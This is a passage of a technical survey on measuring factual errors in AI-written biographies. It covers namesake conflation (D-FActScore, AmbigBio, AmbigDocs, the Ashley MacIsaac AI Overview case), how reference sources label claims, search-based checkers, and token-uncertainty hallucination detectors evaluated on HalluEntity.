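$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[C_i^* \text{ supports } a].$$

In the automatic version, the best fit is the person whose page supports the largest share of the group.

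Suppose a biography of Hanley has ten facts. Six are only on the swimmer's page, three are only on the coach's, and both pages support the statement that he was American. FActScore is 100%. If the text reads like the life of one man, all ten facts form a single group. The swimmer's page supports seven of them and the coach's supports four, so the program links the group to the swimmer, and D-FActScore is 70%. If the text had clearly described two men, the facts would form two groups, each linked to its own page, and D-FActScore would be 100%.

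In a real case from the study, a biography of John Hemming combines facts about three people with that name. It first describes the explorer and historian, then says he attended a school that a second John Hemming attended and earned a physics degree that a third earned. The biography scores 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

Before labeling entities, an annotator must also decide which Dick Hanley the biography describes, because no word in the text is false of every Dick Hanley. If the ten facts are about the swimmer, the three from the coach's page are wrong. If they are about the coach, those three are correct and six others are wrong.

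### What happened with 500 shared names

To find out how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles with the same name. Each name belongs to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search program picked five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and the model had to write a biography using only those. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)", so the model often had enough information to tell the people apart.

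Three freelance fact-checkers labelled 100 biographies from each of three models, and software then scored the same texts. The last two columns of the table show how many people a biography appears to describe and how many real people its facts came from.

| Model | FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (software) | People a reader would see | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
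| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies nearly always read like the life of one person, but on average they contained facts about 1.7 people. Llama scores more than 16 points lower on D-FActScore, which keeps facts about different people separate, than on FActScore. It also ranks above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which helps its FActScore, while Tulu copied less but was better at telling people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate short biography for each person it found.

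The software ranked the models in the same order as the fact-checkers, but its D-FActScores were up to 8 points too high. As a result, it found only about half of the drop for Llama. It counted the people in each text almost exactly as the fact-checkers did, so the extra points probably come from linking the groups to pages or from checking the facts. The human labels are also imperfect. Two people agreed on the number of biographies in at least 90% of texts, but they agreed on only 74% to 85% of the fact labels, depending on the model.

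A checker can easily find support on the wrong page. Gunjal and Durrett used claims from this dataset to test molecular facts. With plain atomic facts, 16.2% of the claims were supported but matched by the checker to more than one person's page. Adding a detail such as a profession reduced this share to 9.2%.

Chiang and Lee also used the software to score five models on all 500 names. ChatGPT's D-FActScore was 1.5 points lower than its FActScore, and the gap for the four open models was between 2 and 9 points. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 86.4%, barely above the 86.0% of the 13-billion version. The larger version included facts about more people but still didn't separate them properly. The scores show that models can merge people, but all five models date from 2023, so the results don't indicate how often current systems do this.

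### How a search brings namesakes together

Search normally reduces factual errors, but it can also cause a model to merge two people who share a name. A search for a name finds pages that contain it, whichever person they describe, and the program then puts those pages into a single request to the model. A model that could have written little about either of two men named Dick Hanley now has accurate details about both, and it can copy every detail correctly and still produce a false biography. Citations don't solve the problem, because each sentence can link to a page that supports it.

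Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, tested whether models merge entities that share a name, using 36,098 questions about such people, places and things. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. A small Llama 2 model, given documents about both, answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-4 named both men and gave each his own dates.

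Lee and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving credit only when an answer included both the fact and the words that identify the person it is about. The models scored between 0.70 and 0.80 when they had a single document. With several documents about different people with the same name, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.23. Merging accounts for only part of this drop, because models also lost points for leaving someone out. GPT-3.5 often gave only one correct answer and omitted the others.

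Showing GPT-4 two example answers that named everyone and kept them apart raised its score to 0.65. Chiang and Lee had also put shared names in their examples and saw no consistent improvement. This may be because each of their example answers described only one of the people, and so never showed a model how to separate two people.

Merging also happens outside research. Ashley MacIsaac is a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him in December 2025 with a Google AI Overview that described him as a sex offender, and cancelled his concert. The false claims were that he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry (The Canadian Press, 2026).

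Infonews.ca reported that MacIsaac later learned the claims came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin also traces them to another person, from Newfoundland, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*. Google responded in general terms that its features can "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The First Nation apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario but ended the case on 29 July 2026, and 105.9 The Region notes that no court had tested his claims.

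The two men shared only a surname, as did the two Senators Grundy. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes shared names as one of two main difficulties in telling people apart, since "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle. The other is that one person can have several names. A program that matches names loosely, to avoid missing someone's other names, will also match more of the wrong people.

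MacIsaac's case also shows a weakness in D-FActScore. The metric links each group of facts to the person who fits it best, which is fair if the request was only a name. But the First Nation had booked a particular fiddler. If an answer about him consisted mostly of another man's convictions, the metric would link those facts to the other man, and the answer could score well because it described that man accurately. When the request makes clear who the subject is, the checker should use that person's page from the start.

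### Newer models and shared names

More recent tests suggest that current models can separate namesakes if they have the right evidence. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) asked five models whether historical names from the Mongol world referred to the same person. Five of the questions involved two different people with identical names. Every model got all five wrong when given only the names, as expected, since identical names contain nothing to tell the two people apart. When the models also had source passages about dates, relatives and political setting, they answered these questions correctly except for one case in which a model declined to decide. Five questions are very few, but the result fits the Grundy example, in which the dates alone rule out a single senator.

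Shared coauthors can also mislead a model into treating two people as one. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) gave Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet 372 pairs of transport researchers with the same surname, the same first initial and at least two coauthors in common. The models had to decide whether the names in each pair belonged to one person. They agreed on only 42% of the pairs, usually by answering "unsure". Both were confident that the names belonged to one person in seven pairs, but they were wrong about one of them. The two researchers in that pair had different Korean given names, but their shared coauthors misled both models.

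Neither study tested biography writing, so neither shows how often a current system would merge two people's lives in one biography. Some benchmarks are designed to avoid the problem. Robertson and colleagues add details such as "(1951–2014)" after Robin Williams's name to specify which Robin Williams they mean. This is reasonable for testing what a model knows about him, but it makes their error rates a poor guide to requests that give only a name.

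A system can also ask the user which person they mean. *mimeo* (2026), a program that collects an expert's public work and turns it into instructions for AI agents, runs one web search and one model call to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the user chooses a person before the program gathers sources, or the program stops if no user is present. This keeps the program from mixing pages about an economist and a basketball coach who share a name, as long as the first search finds both. The search might miss a private person with a famous namesake.

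Biographies of private people are also the hardest to check, because D-FActScore needs a separate page for each person. Wikipedia has already sorted the facts about the two Dick Hanleys into two articles, but nobody has done this for most names on the web. Chiang and Lee give the example of a computer science doctoral student without a Wikipedia article. A checker might find a LinkedIn profile and several lists of papers under the student's name, and would first have to work out which belong to the same person.

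## Unsupported, false or merely unmentioned: checking a life against reference sources

Even with the right person's page, a checker will find claims that the page neither supports nor contradicts. Most datasets have only two labels, so these claims usually get the same label as false ones. This may not matter much for a well-documented senator, but it can determine most of the labels for a person with a short page or none.

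### Four states of a claim

A reference source may contain a passage that supports a claim, a passage that contradicts it, both, or neither.

| State | Supporting passage | Contradicting passage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Yes | No | Lanny Flaherty was an actor |
| Contradicted | No | Yes | Flaherty was born in Pensacola, Florida |
| Unmentioned | No | No | The actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated money to charities |
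| Disputed | Yes | Yes | The architect Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936 |

These states describe only how a claim relates to the source, so a confirmed claim is false if the source is wrong, and an unmentioned claim may well be true.

Min and colleagues use "Not-supported" both for facts that Wikipedia contradicts and for facts it doesn't cover. Song and colleagues started with four labels. Three annotators compared 320 claims from many kinds of generated text, including biographies, with Google search results. They found 55% of the claims supported, 2.8% contradicted, 40% inconclusive for lack of evidence and 2.2% inconclusive because the results conflicted. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the last three groups into "unsupported". Only 16 of the 144 claims in the merged group had any evidence against them.

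That share would probably have been higher if the annotators had read whole pages. They saw at most ten search results per claim, each with a title, a link and a short extract, so "unmentioned" here means missing from those extracts. Some claims were also too vague to check. One was that a systematic review on nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, with nothing to show which review was meant.

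When the only labels are "supported" and "unsupported", a disputed claim can receive either one. Under Song and colleagues' rule, a claim with evidence for and against it is unsupported. FActScore assumes that its source contains no conflicts, so the label depends on which passage the annotator or program finds. The same sentence about Costa's age could therefore be labelled supported under FActScore but unsupported under Song and colleagues' rule.

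### What thirty unsupported facts turned out to be

The thirty unsupported PerplexityAI facts that Min and colleagues reread show what a single label can hide.

| What they found | Facts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts particular words | 10 | 33.3% |
| A sentence contradicts the claim less directly | 3 | 10.0% |
| The claim is missing from the page as a whole | 7 | 23.3% |
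| The statement is subjective | 5 | 16.7% |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | 10.0% |
| The statement is irrelevant to the subject | 1 | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | 3.3% |

The contradictions in the first row are the easiest to check. PerplexityAI gave November 2023 instead of November 2020 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, and it listed the baseball player Eric Hacker as Pitcher of the Year instead of Pitcher of the Week. The second row takes more reading to check. One biography described King James II as the grandfather of the politician William Waldegrave, but Wikipedia describes the king as the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave, for whom the family title was created.

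Annotators typically made mistakes when the information was on a page other than the subject's own. One biography described the writer Zamfir Arbore as a staff member of *Românul*. Wikipedia's page about *Românul* lists him, but his own page doesn't mention it. A program that searches only the subject's page, as FActScore's estimator does, would make the same mistake every time.

In the case where Wikipedia itself was wrong, a table on the page about the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala correctly listed one award for his film *Kick*, but a sentence on the same page credited the film with several. PerplexityAI repeated that sentence, copying Wikipedia's error.

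In all, Wikipedia contradicted 13 of the 30 facts. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. The facts also came from a system that could search, and a system that writes from memory might produce a different mixture because it has no search results to copy opinions from.

### When a missing fact counts as evidence

Two of the seven page-level cases show that some omissions suggest an error more strongly than others. In the first, PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. In the second, it said Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities over the years, which his page doesn't mention. Min and colleagues put both in the same category, although an actor's page is much more likely to mention a film role than a donation.

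How much an omission proves depends on how likely the source would be to include the fact if it were true. Call that chance $m$, and let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true before anyone checks. If the source would never include the claim when it is false, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{unmentioned}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose a claim starts with an even chance of being true, and let $m$ be the probability that the reference page would mention it if it were true. For a Nobel Prize, $m$ might be 0.99, because almost any page about a laureate will include the prize. If the page doesn't mention it, the probability that the claim is true falls from 50% to 1%. For a notable film role, $m$ might be 0.8, and the probability falls to 17%. For a charity donation, $m$ might be 0.1, and it falls only to 47%. These values of $m$ are guesses, but using a two-way label also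 involves a guess, because every omission is then treated as if $m$ were close to 1.

The value of $m$ also depends on the person. A long page about a head of state probably includes every public office she held, while a four-line page may leave out most of a person's career. Even important facts can be missing. When Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT facts about little-known people, they found support for three. One was the title of Hibo Wardere's memoir, which was on Google Books but not in Wikipedia.

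This check gives a rough idea of how much gaps in Wikipedia contribute to the low scores of obscure subjects. Wikipedia supported 16% of ChatGPT's statements about the rarest group. If a tenth of the unsupported 84% were true, the score would rise to about 24%. The sample is too small to rule out a share as high as 26%, but even that would raise the score only to 38%, compared with 80% for the best-known group. Most of the difference between the two groups therefore seems to come from real errors, unless many of the true facts missing from Wikipedia are also missing from the web.

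The choice of source matters even more for serious accusations. Arve Hjalmar Holmen has no public profile, so the absence of a murder conviction from Wikipedia is no evidence about him. Norwegian newspapers, however, would almost certainly have covered a trial for the murder of two children, so a search of them that finds no such report is strong evidence against the claim, even though no page contradicts it.

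Yeh and colleagues searched Google for entities that GPT-4o had labelled as true, contradicting FActScore's labels, but this addressed only some of Wikipedia's omissions. GPT-4o was given the original labels and would normally have followed them, so HalluEntity may still count many true facts as hallucinations because Wikipedia doesn't mention them. The recheck also could not catch entities that the original annotators had wrongly accepted, because it covered only those they had rejected.

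### Where Wikipedia disagrees with itself

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often one part of English Wikipedia contradicts another. They drew 700 atomic facts at random and checked them with CLAIRE, a program in which a language model searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers treat this as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

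Costa's age is one of their examples. The page about his fellow architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own page gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, which makes him 34. If a generated biography of Niemeyer repeated the first age and one of Costa stated the second, a checker that reads only the subject's page would mark both ages correct.

Biographies are especially prone to this problem because they contain so many dates. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, which Semnani and colleagues gathered from important articles on many topics, 54.7% were numerical. About two fifths of those were differences of just one, many of them in historical dates or years. If a model gives a birth year that is one year off from Wikipedia's, it may have copied the year from a different page.

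A typical ChatGPT biography from 2023 had 35 facts. If these were like random facts from Wikipedia, about one would conflict with another Wikipedia page. Such conflicts mattered little when 42% of the facts lacked support, but they matter more for gpt-5-thinking, which had error rates of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it in OpenAI's measurements. Those rates are about as low as Wikipedia's own rate of contradiction, so a test that accepted whichever Wikipedia page it found first could not measure them reliably.

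Finding contradictions automatically is also hard. Nearly half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were false alarms. On a test set with a more even mix of consistent and inconsistent facts, its AUROC was 75.1%. All the systems Semnani and colleagues tried often confused people who share a name. These systems also mistook harmless differences, such as a rounded number or two facts about different periods, for contradictions.

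### Old copies, other languages and people without a page

Wikipedia changes every day, so researchers usually check against a saved copy. Min and colleagues gave their estimator the English Wikipedia of 1 April 2023. If a newer model correctly states that Flaherty died in February 2024, the estimator will find no support for the claim in that copy, and the model's score will fall. Checking against the live page avoids this problem but makes results harder to repeat. According to Semnani and colleagues, editors have since resolved many of the contradictions in an earlier dataset that relied on Wikipedia's own warning tags, so its labels are partly out of date.

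The language edition used for checking also affects the results. Min and colleagues sampled people from four regions of the world but had annotators check every claim against English Wikipedia. A Brazilian politician may have a long page in Portuguese and a short one in English, so an omission from the English page is weak evidence that a claim is false. Translation can also create false contradictions. Semnani and colleagues' program treated "DoriMusu 1" and "Dreams 1" as conflicting titles, although they are the Japanese and English names of one album. The researchers did not compare language editions, so their 3.3% figure covers only English Wikipedia.

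Many subjects have no Wikipedia page. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things that users had mentioned to chatbots. For 52% of the names, none of the pages it collected from Google's top ten results came from Wikipedia. FActScore chose only subjects with a Wikipedia page, so its results can't show how models do on subjects without one.

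The researchers prompted 15 models for information about each name and checked the answers against the web pages. People were one of the harder categories. The pages supported 92.3% of GPT-4o's statements overall and 88.2% of those about people. For the much smaller Mistral 7B, the figures were 75.1% and 58.9%. Claude 3 Haiku did slightly better on people than overall, but it declined to answer more than a quarter of all requests. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

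In a further comparison, all eight models gave fewer fully supported answers about names without a Wikipedia page. Some of that drop may come from the sources, because fewer or poorer pages leave more true statements unmentioned. Zhao and colleagues reread the unsupported facts about 50 of the names and found that 19% to 27% were not real mistakes, depending on the model. Either the search had missed the relevant passage or the checking model had misjudged it.

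Even this benchmark leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers removed names with more than one meaning and names for which no usable web page remained. The first rule would exclude a private person with a common name, such as the doctoral student without a Wikipedia article, and the second might too.

### Searching the web instead

Checking against the web fills many of these gaps. SAFE, the 2024 evaluator that reused FActScore's splitting prompt, was an early automatic system that does this. It splits an answer into claims, replaces vague references such as "he", drops claims it classifies as irrelevant, and uses a language model to check the rest against Google results. According to Song and colleagues, the relevance check sometimes removes verifiable claims, and checking 100 claims one at a time takes about 35 minutes.

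VeriScore skips the rewriting and the relevance check because it extracts self-contained claims from the start. It searches Google for each claim, collects up to ten results, and asks a model whether the results support the claim. People judged the first result useful for 35.6% of claims and the tenth for 13.3%. When three people checked the same 50 claims against the same results, all three agreed on 82%. *Only Say What You Know* still used this procedure in 2026, including its division of claims into supported ones and all others.

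The choice between Wikipedia and Google may matter little when comparing models. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google, and its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. But long answers tend to contain more claims of both kinds whatever the source, which raises both correlations. The correlation is also lower for unsupported claims, where a gap in the source would matter most. The test questions covered 38 broad topics, and a test limited to little-known people might show a larger difference between the two sources.

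The web also has more disagreements than a single encyclopedia. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported facts from two models that could search, and traced 17.65% of them to web pages that contradicted each other. One page listed Dongmei Zhang as Assistant Managing Director of Microsoft Research Asia, and another as Deputy Managing Director. Both pages may have been right when they were written. A checker would need their dates to know whether the model was wrong or just used the older page.

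### How Obeso and colleagues label entities

SAFE and VeriScore check rewritten claims, so they don't label the model's own words. Obeso and colleagues needed enough labels on the original tokens to train a detector. They asked several open models long questions on many subjects, including 500 biography requests taken from Min and colleagues' work. Each question ended with a request for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which makes invented details more likely.

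Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then received each question and answer and labelled the answer as follows:

1. Find the people, organisations, places, dates, events, quantities and citations in the text.
2. Copy the shortest span that contains each one, word for word.
3. Search the web to check it.
4. Label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and add a short note on the reason.

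The prompt requires an entity to be correct in its context. It also tells Claude to ignore small technicalities, look for things the other model had "clearly bullshitted", and be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims. If Claude can't confidently confirm such a claim from its own knowledge or the sources, it must choose "Insufficient Information" instead of guessing.

This last rule lets Claude rely on its memory as well as on web pages. Claude can therefore mark a claim "supported" because it is confident, without having found a page, and could accept a familiar falsehood. It could also fail to mark a true fact about a little-known person as "supported", since such a fact is likely to be both specific and obscure.

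A program then matches each span to the original text and discards any it can't find, because the labelling model can hallucinate too. In one example, the model flagged a $5 million investment in Facebook by Accel Partners, but the answer had never mentioned Accel Partners. The matching doesn't check whether the labels on the remaining spans are right.

Obeso and colleagues count spans labeled either "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. Each token in a span takes the span's label. Everything outside the marked spans counts as not hallucinated, including any error that Claude failed to mark.

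The merger simplifies training because the detector has only two classes to learn. But "Insufficient Information" means only that Claude's searches found no support, not that no reliable source supports the claim. If a biography of the doctoral student correctly names her secondary school, but the only record is in a yearbook that isn't online, the school's name will count as hallucinated. A detector trained on such labels could learn to flag obscure facts along with false ones.

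### What an audit of the labels found

One person checked 50 spans for Obeso and colleagues without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with 84% of them. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check also covered only spans that Claude had picked out, so it couldn't detect errors Claude missed.

The test with 904 planted errors measures those. Each of the 100 texts contained about nine subtle errors, such as a wrong date or a quotation credited to the wrong person.

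The labelling procedure caught 729 of them, or 80.6%. Every span Claude marked that overlapped a planted error got one of the two labels that count as hallucinated, so all 175 misses were errors Claude never marked. A more thorough first step might have helped with these, but asking Claude to search harder would not have. The perfect record on marked errors is also partly due to merging the two labels, because an answer of "Insufficient Information" counted as a success.

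Claude gave a label that counts as hallucinated to 15.8% of the spans it marked in unchanged parts of the texts. These facts came from Wikipedia, which is easy to search, so Obeso and colleagues think the procedure may do worse on ordinary generated text. Contradictions within Wikipedia occur at a rate of around 3%, so they could explain only a few of the false alarms.

Suppose a biography has 40 entities and 6 of them are wrong. At these rates, the procedure would flag

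$$6 \times 0.806 \approx 4.8 \text{ wrong entities} \quad\text{and}\quad 34 \times 0.158 \approx 5.4 \text{ correct ones.}$$

That makes about ten alarms, five correct and five false, and one error goes unnoticed. An editor who deleted every flagged detail would remove about as many true details as false ones.

The false alarms also distort the overall error rate. If $\pi$ is the true share of wrong entities, the share that the procedure flags will be about

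$$q = 0.806\,\pi + 0.158\,(1-\pi).$$

For this biography, $\pi$ is 15% but $q$ is 25.5%. Even a biography with no errors would appear to be 15.8% wrong. The problem grows as models improve. If 3.7% of the entities in one set of biographies were wrong and 1.0% in another, matching the rates OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking's claims, the procedure would give about 18.2% and 16.4%, making a nearly fourfold difference look small.

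Somebody who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $\pi$ and correct the average. But this works only if the rates measured on the planted errors also hold for the new text, and it doesn't show which of the ten alarms are false.

As a further check, Obeso and colleagues had a larger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 answers. Their detectors' AUROC was about 0.01 higher against Opus's labels than against Sonnet's, so the choice between the two models made little difference. However, both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes.

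### Telling contradiction from invention

Some datasets distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones, as Mishra and colleagues did with their six types of error. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) define a factual contradiction as a claim that conflicts with verifiable facts, and a factual fabrication as one that is invented, unverifiable or unsupported. They tested separately whether models could recognise each type, using about 1,600 responses per type. Some responses came from Mishra and colleagues' student-annotated collection, and GPT-4o had planted a single error in each of the others.

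Five of the six judges were "decision models", which choose between fixed answers and give each a probability instead of writing an explanation. The sixth was GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of erroneous responses a judge catches and the share of other responses it correctly passes. GPT-6 Sol scored about 82% on both contradictions and fabrications. One decision model had the group's highest score on contradictions, 78.9%, and another had its highest on fabrications, 82.7%.

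All six judges did 12 to 18 points better on fabrications than on contradictions when the errors were planted, but there was no consistent difference when the errors were natural. These results therefore don't establish that fabrications are easier to spot in general. GPT-4o may have planted fabrications that stood out, as some of those in other planted datasets did.

The judges also had no reference text for either task. They saw only the response and, where available, the request, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. A judge without sources can't tell whether a claim is missing from the record or only from its own memory. Separate labels are better than a single one, but for a claim about where an obscure doctoral student studied, "fabricated" would still mostly mean that the judge didn't recognize the claim. To tell fabricated claims from unfamiliar ones, a checker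 would need the four states and a search thorough enough that not finding a claim counts as evidence against it.

### One life checked against its own records

In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), Renze had an unusually complete set of records to check against because she was checking an account of her own life. In 2025 she used OpenAI models to draft a book of 366 short first-person entries, one for each day of the year, each built around a remembered scene. The documented inputs were a template, two sample days with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. The models did not receive her records.

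A language model later compared every scene with two memoirs she wrote, a large collection of her articles and talks, and other sources. The audit excluded the generated book and the chat logs as sources because they were not independent evidence for their own contents.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real people or places, but an invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
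| Unverified | Nothing in the records matches | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that something is false | 19 | 5.2% |

When each day is labelled only as verified or not, 96.7% of the days fail, compared with 5.2% when only contradictions count as failures. Renze calls the first number a rate of failed verification and reserves "fabricated" for the second, because an unverified scene may have happened without anyone recording it. The middle categories also vary between raters. Two other model-based raters each relabelled 60 days, and the share of "weak" days ranged from 43% to 82% across the three sets of ratings. The raters agreed much more closely on whether a scene was verified at all.

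Neither number is an estimate for ordinary biographies, because the book called for intimate anecdotes that few people record, such as crying over work at two in the morning. The chance $m$ that a true scene would appear in the records is low, so a scene's absence from them is weak evidence that it is false. Giving newer models excerpts from the records helped, but 83.3% of the regenerated days still failed. Even with the excerpts, a scene could fail because it was private rather than false.

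The subject herself can settle some of these cases. Renze gave written rulings on four points, and these overrode the model's verdicts. In one, she confirmed that claims about her education were true, though the audit had listed them as a recurring false statement in the book.

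## Finding wrong entities from the model's uncertainty

Few people have records as complete as Renze's, and searching the web for every claim is slow. A detector based on uncertainty needs no reference source. It uses the probabilities a language model computes for each token, on the assumption that they are more spread out where the model has no fact to reproduce. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the one it generates is likely to be wrong.

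Birth dates should work the same way. If a model has learned that Lanny Flaherty was born in July, it should give "July" most of the probability after "born on". Otherwise, it should spread the probability across the twelve months. But probabilities can also be spread out for harmless reasons, and a model can give a false date a high probability. Yeh and colleagues tested how much these problems matter by running five uncertainty scores on HalluEntity, their collection of 157 labelled ChatGPT biographies.

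### Five scores for a token

Each score assigns the token $x_i$ a number $y_i$ based on the preceding text $x_{<i}$. A higher number is meant to indicate an error.

The likelihood score depends only on the probability of the token that appears in the text:

$$y_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

A token with a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6.

Entropy depends on every token $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ that could have come next:

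$$y_i = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i}).$$

If twelve months are equally likely, the entropy is $\log 12 \approx 2.5$, whichever month appears. If the model gives "July" a probability of 95% but the text has "December", the entropy is low and the likelihood score is high.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to ignore differences in wording. It takes the ten most likely tokens at a position and uses a second model, trained to recognise entailment and contradiction, to compare each alternative with the token in the text. If $E$ is the total probability of the alternatives that agree with the text and $C$ is the total for those that contradict it, then

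$$y_i = -\log \frac{E}{E + C}.$$

Suppose that after "Lanny Flaherty is an American" the model gives "actor" a probability of 40%, and "performer", "politician" and "film" 20% each. If the second model classifies "performer" as agreeing with "actor", "politician" as contradicting it and "film" as neither, the score is $-\log(0.6/0.8) \approx 0.29$. The likelihood score would be 0.92, because it counts "performer" against "actor".

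SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", multiplies the likelihood score by a measure of how much the token matters to the sentence $x$:

$$y_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \times \left[1 - \text{sim}(x,\, x \setminus x_i)\right].$$

Here $x \setminus x_i$ is the sentence without the token, and "sim" is the similarity in meaning of the two versions, as computed by another model. Deleting "an" barely changes the meaning, so the score for "an" is close to zero even if the word was unlikely.

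Focus is the most complicated of the five. It gives zero to every token outside a set of keywords $\mathcal{K}$, which a language-processing program picks out by part of speech and type of name. For the keywords,

$$y_i = h_i + 0.9\,u_i, \qquad h_i = -\log \hat{p}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + 2^{H_i}, \qquad u_i = \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\, y_j.$$

The adjusted probability $\hat{p}$ gives extra weight to words that occur in few documents. $H_i$ is the entropy of these adjusted probabilities in bits, so $2^{H_i}$ is roughly the number of likely options. For example, it is 12 when twelve months are equally likely.

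The term $u_i$ carries over uncertainty from earlier tokens. The weights $a_{ij}$ come from the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the current one, and they add up to 1. An age at death calculated from a false birth year gets a low score from its likelihood alone, but Focus can still give it a high score if the model attended strongly to the year.

### From tokens to entities

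HalluEntity has one label for each entity, so Yeh and colleagues average the scores of its $n$ tokens:

$$y^{e} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in e} y_i.$$

Averaging uncertainty over an entity's tokens can hide an error. Suppose the three tokens of "Pensacola, Florida" score 3.0, 0.1 and 0.2. The town was a guess, but the state was easy to predict from it, so the average is only 1.1. A correct "who" elsewhere in the sentence could score higher just because the sentence could have continued differently.

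Obeso and colleagues use the highest token score instead, which would give the place 3.0. They point out that in a span such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong.

### Results on HalluEntity

The table shows the results when Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, computed the probabilities. The last two columns convert precision and recall into counts for an average biography, which has 120 units, 18 of them wrong. These counts are based on the threshold with the best F1 for each score.

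| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Wrong units found (of 18) | Correct units flagged (of 102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 13 | 61 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 15 | 78 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 18 | 102 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 9 | 26 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 12 | 19 |

Likelihood and entropy are only slightly better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of 0.15. CCP does best when it flags every unit in the biography, including commas. Its AUPRC is above chance, so the units it scores highest are wrong more often than randomly chosen ones, but this advantage disappears further down the ranking.

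Focus is clearly the best of the five scores, but an editor using it would find 12 errors among 31 flags and miss 6 others. Even these figures are optimistic, because Yeh and colleagues used the correct labels to choose each threshold. Computing a score for the whole dataset took only 30 seconds to 5 minutes, depending on the model and the score.

Changing the model made much less difference than changing the score. Across 17 open models, the AUROC for likelihood ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 and for Focus from 0.74 to 0.79. Larger models were rarely much better than smaller ones from the same family. The main exception was Google's Gemma 2, whose AUPRC with Focus rose from 0.28 with 9 billion parameters to 0.40 with 27 billion. Phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters, had the best results for likelihood and entropy. The best CCP threshold flagged everything for every model except Phi-2,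 where it found just 5 of the 18 errors.

### Why correct text can look uncertain

A biography of the actress Taral Hicks correctly lists three of her films, *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*, which could come in any order. If a model gives each film a probability of one third at the start of the list, the first film listed has a likelihood score of 1.1, the same as a guess among three birthplaces of which only one is right. Yeh and colleagues identify this as a common reason for high uncertainty on correct names. CCP should help when two wordings mean the same thing, but these titles name different films.

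Focus rarely misses wrong named entities but often flags correct ones, including "American" and *A Bronx Tale* in the biography of Hicks. With other words, it often misses wrong ones and rarely flags correct ones, because it gives a score of zero to tokens outside its keyword set. It could therefore miss an invented verb such as "resigned".

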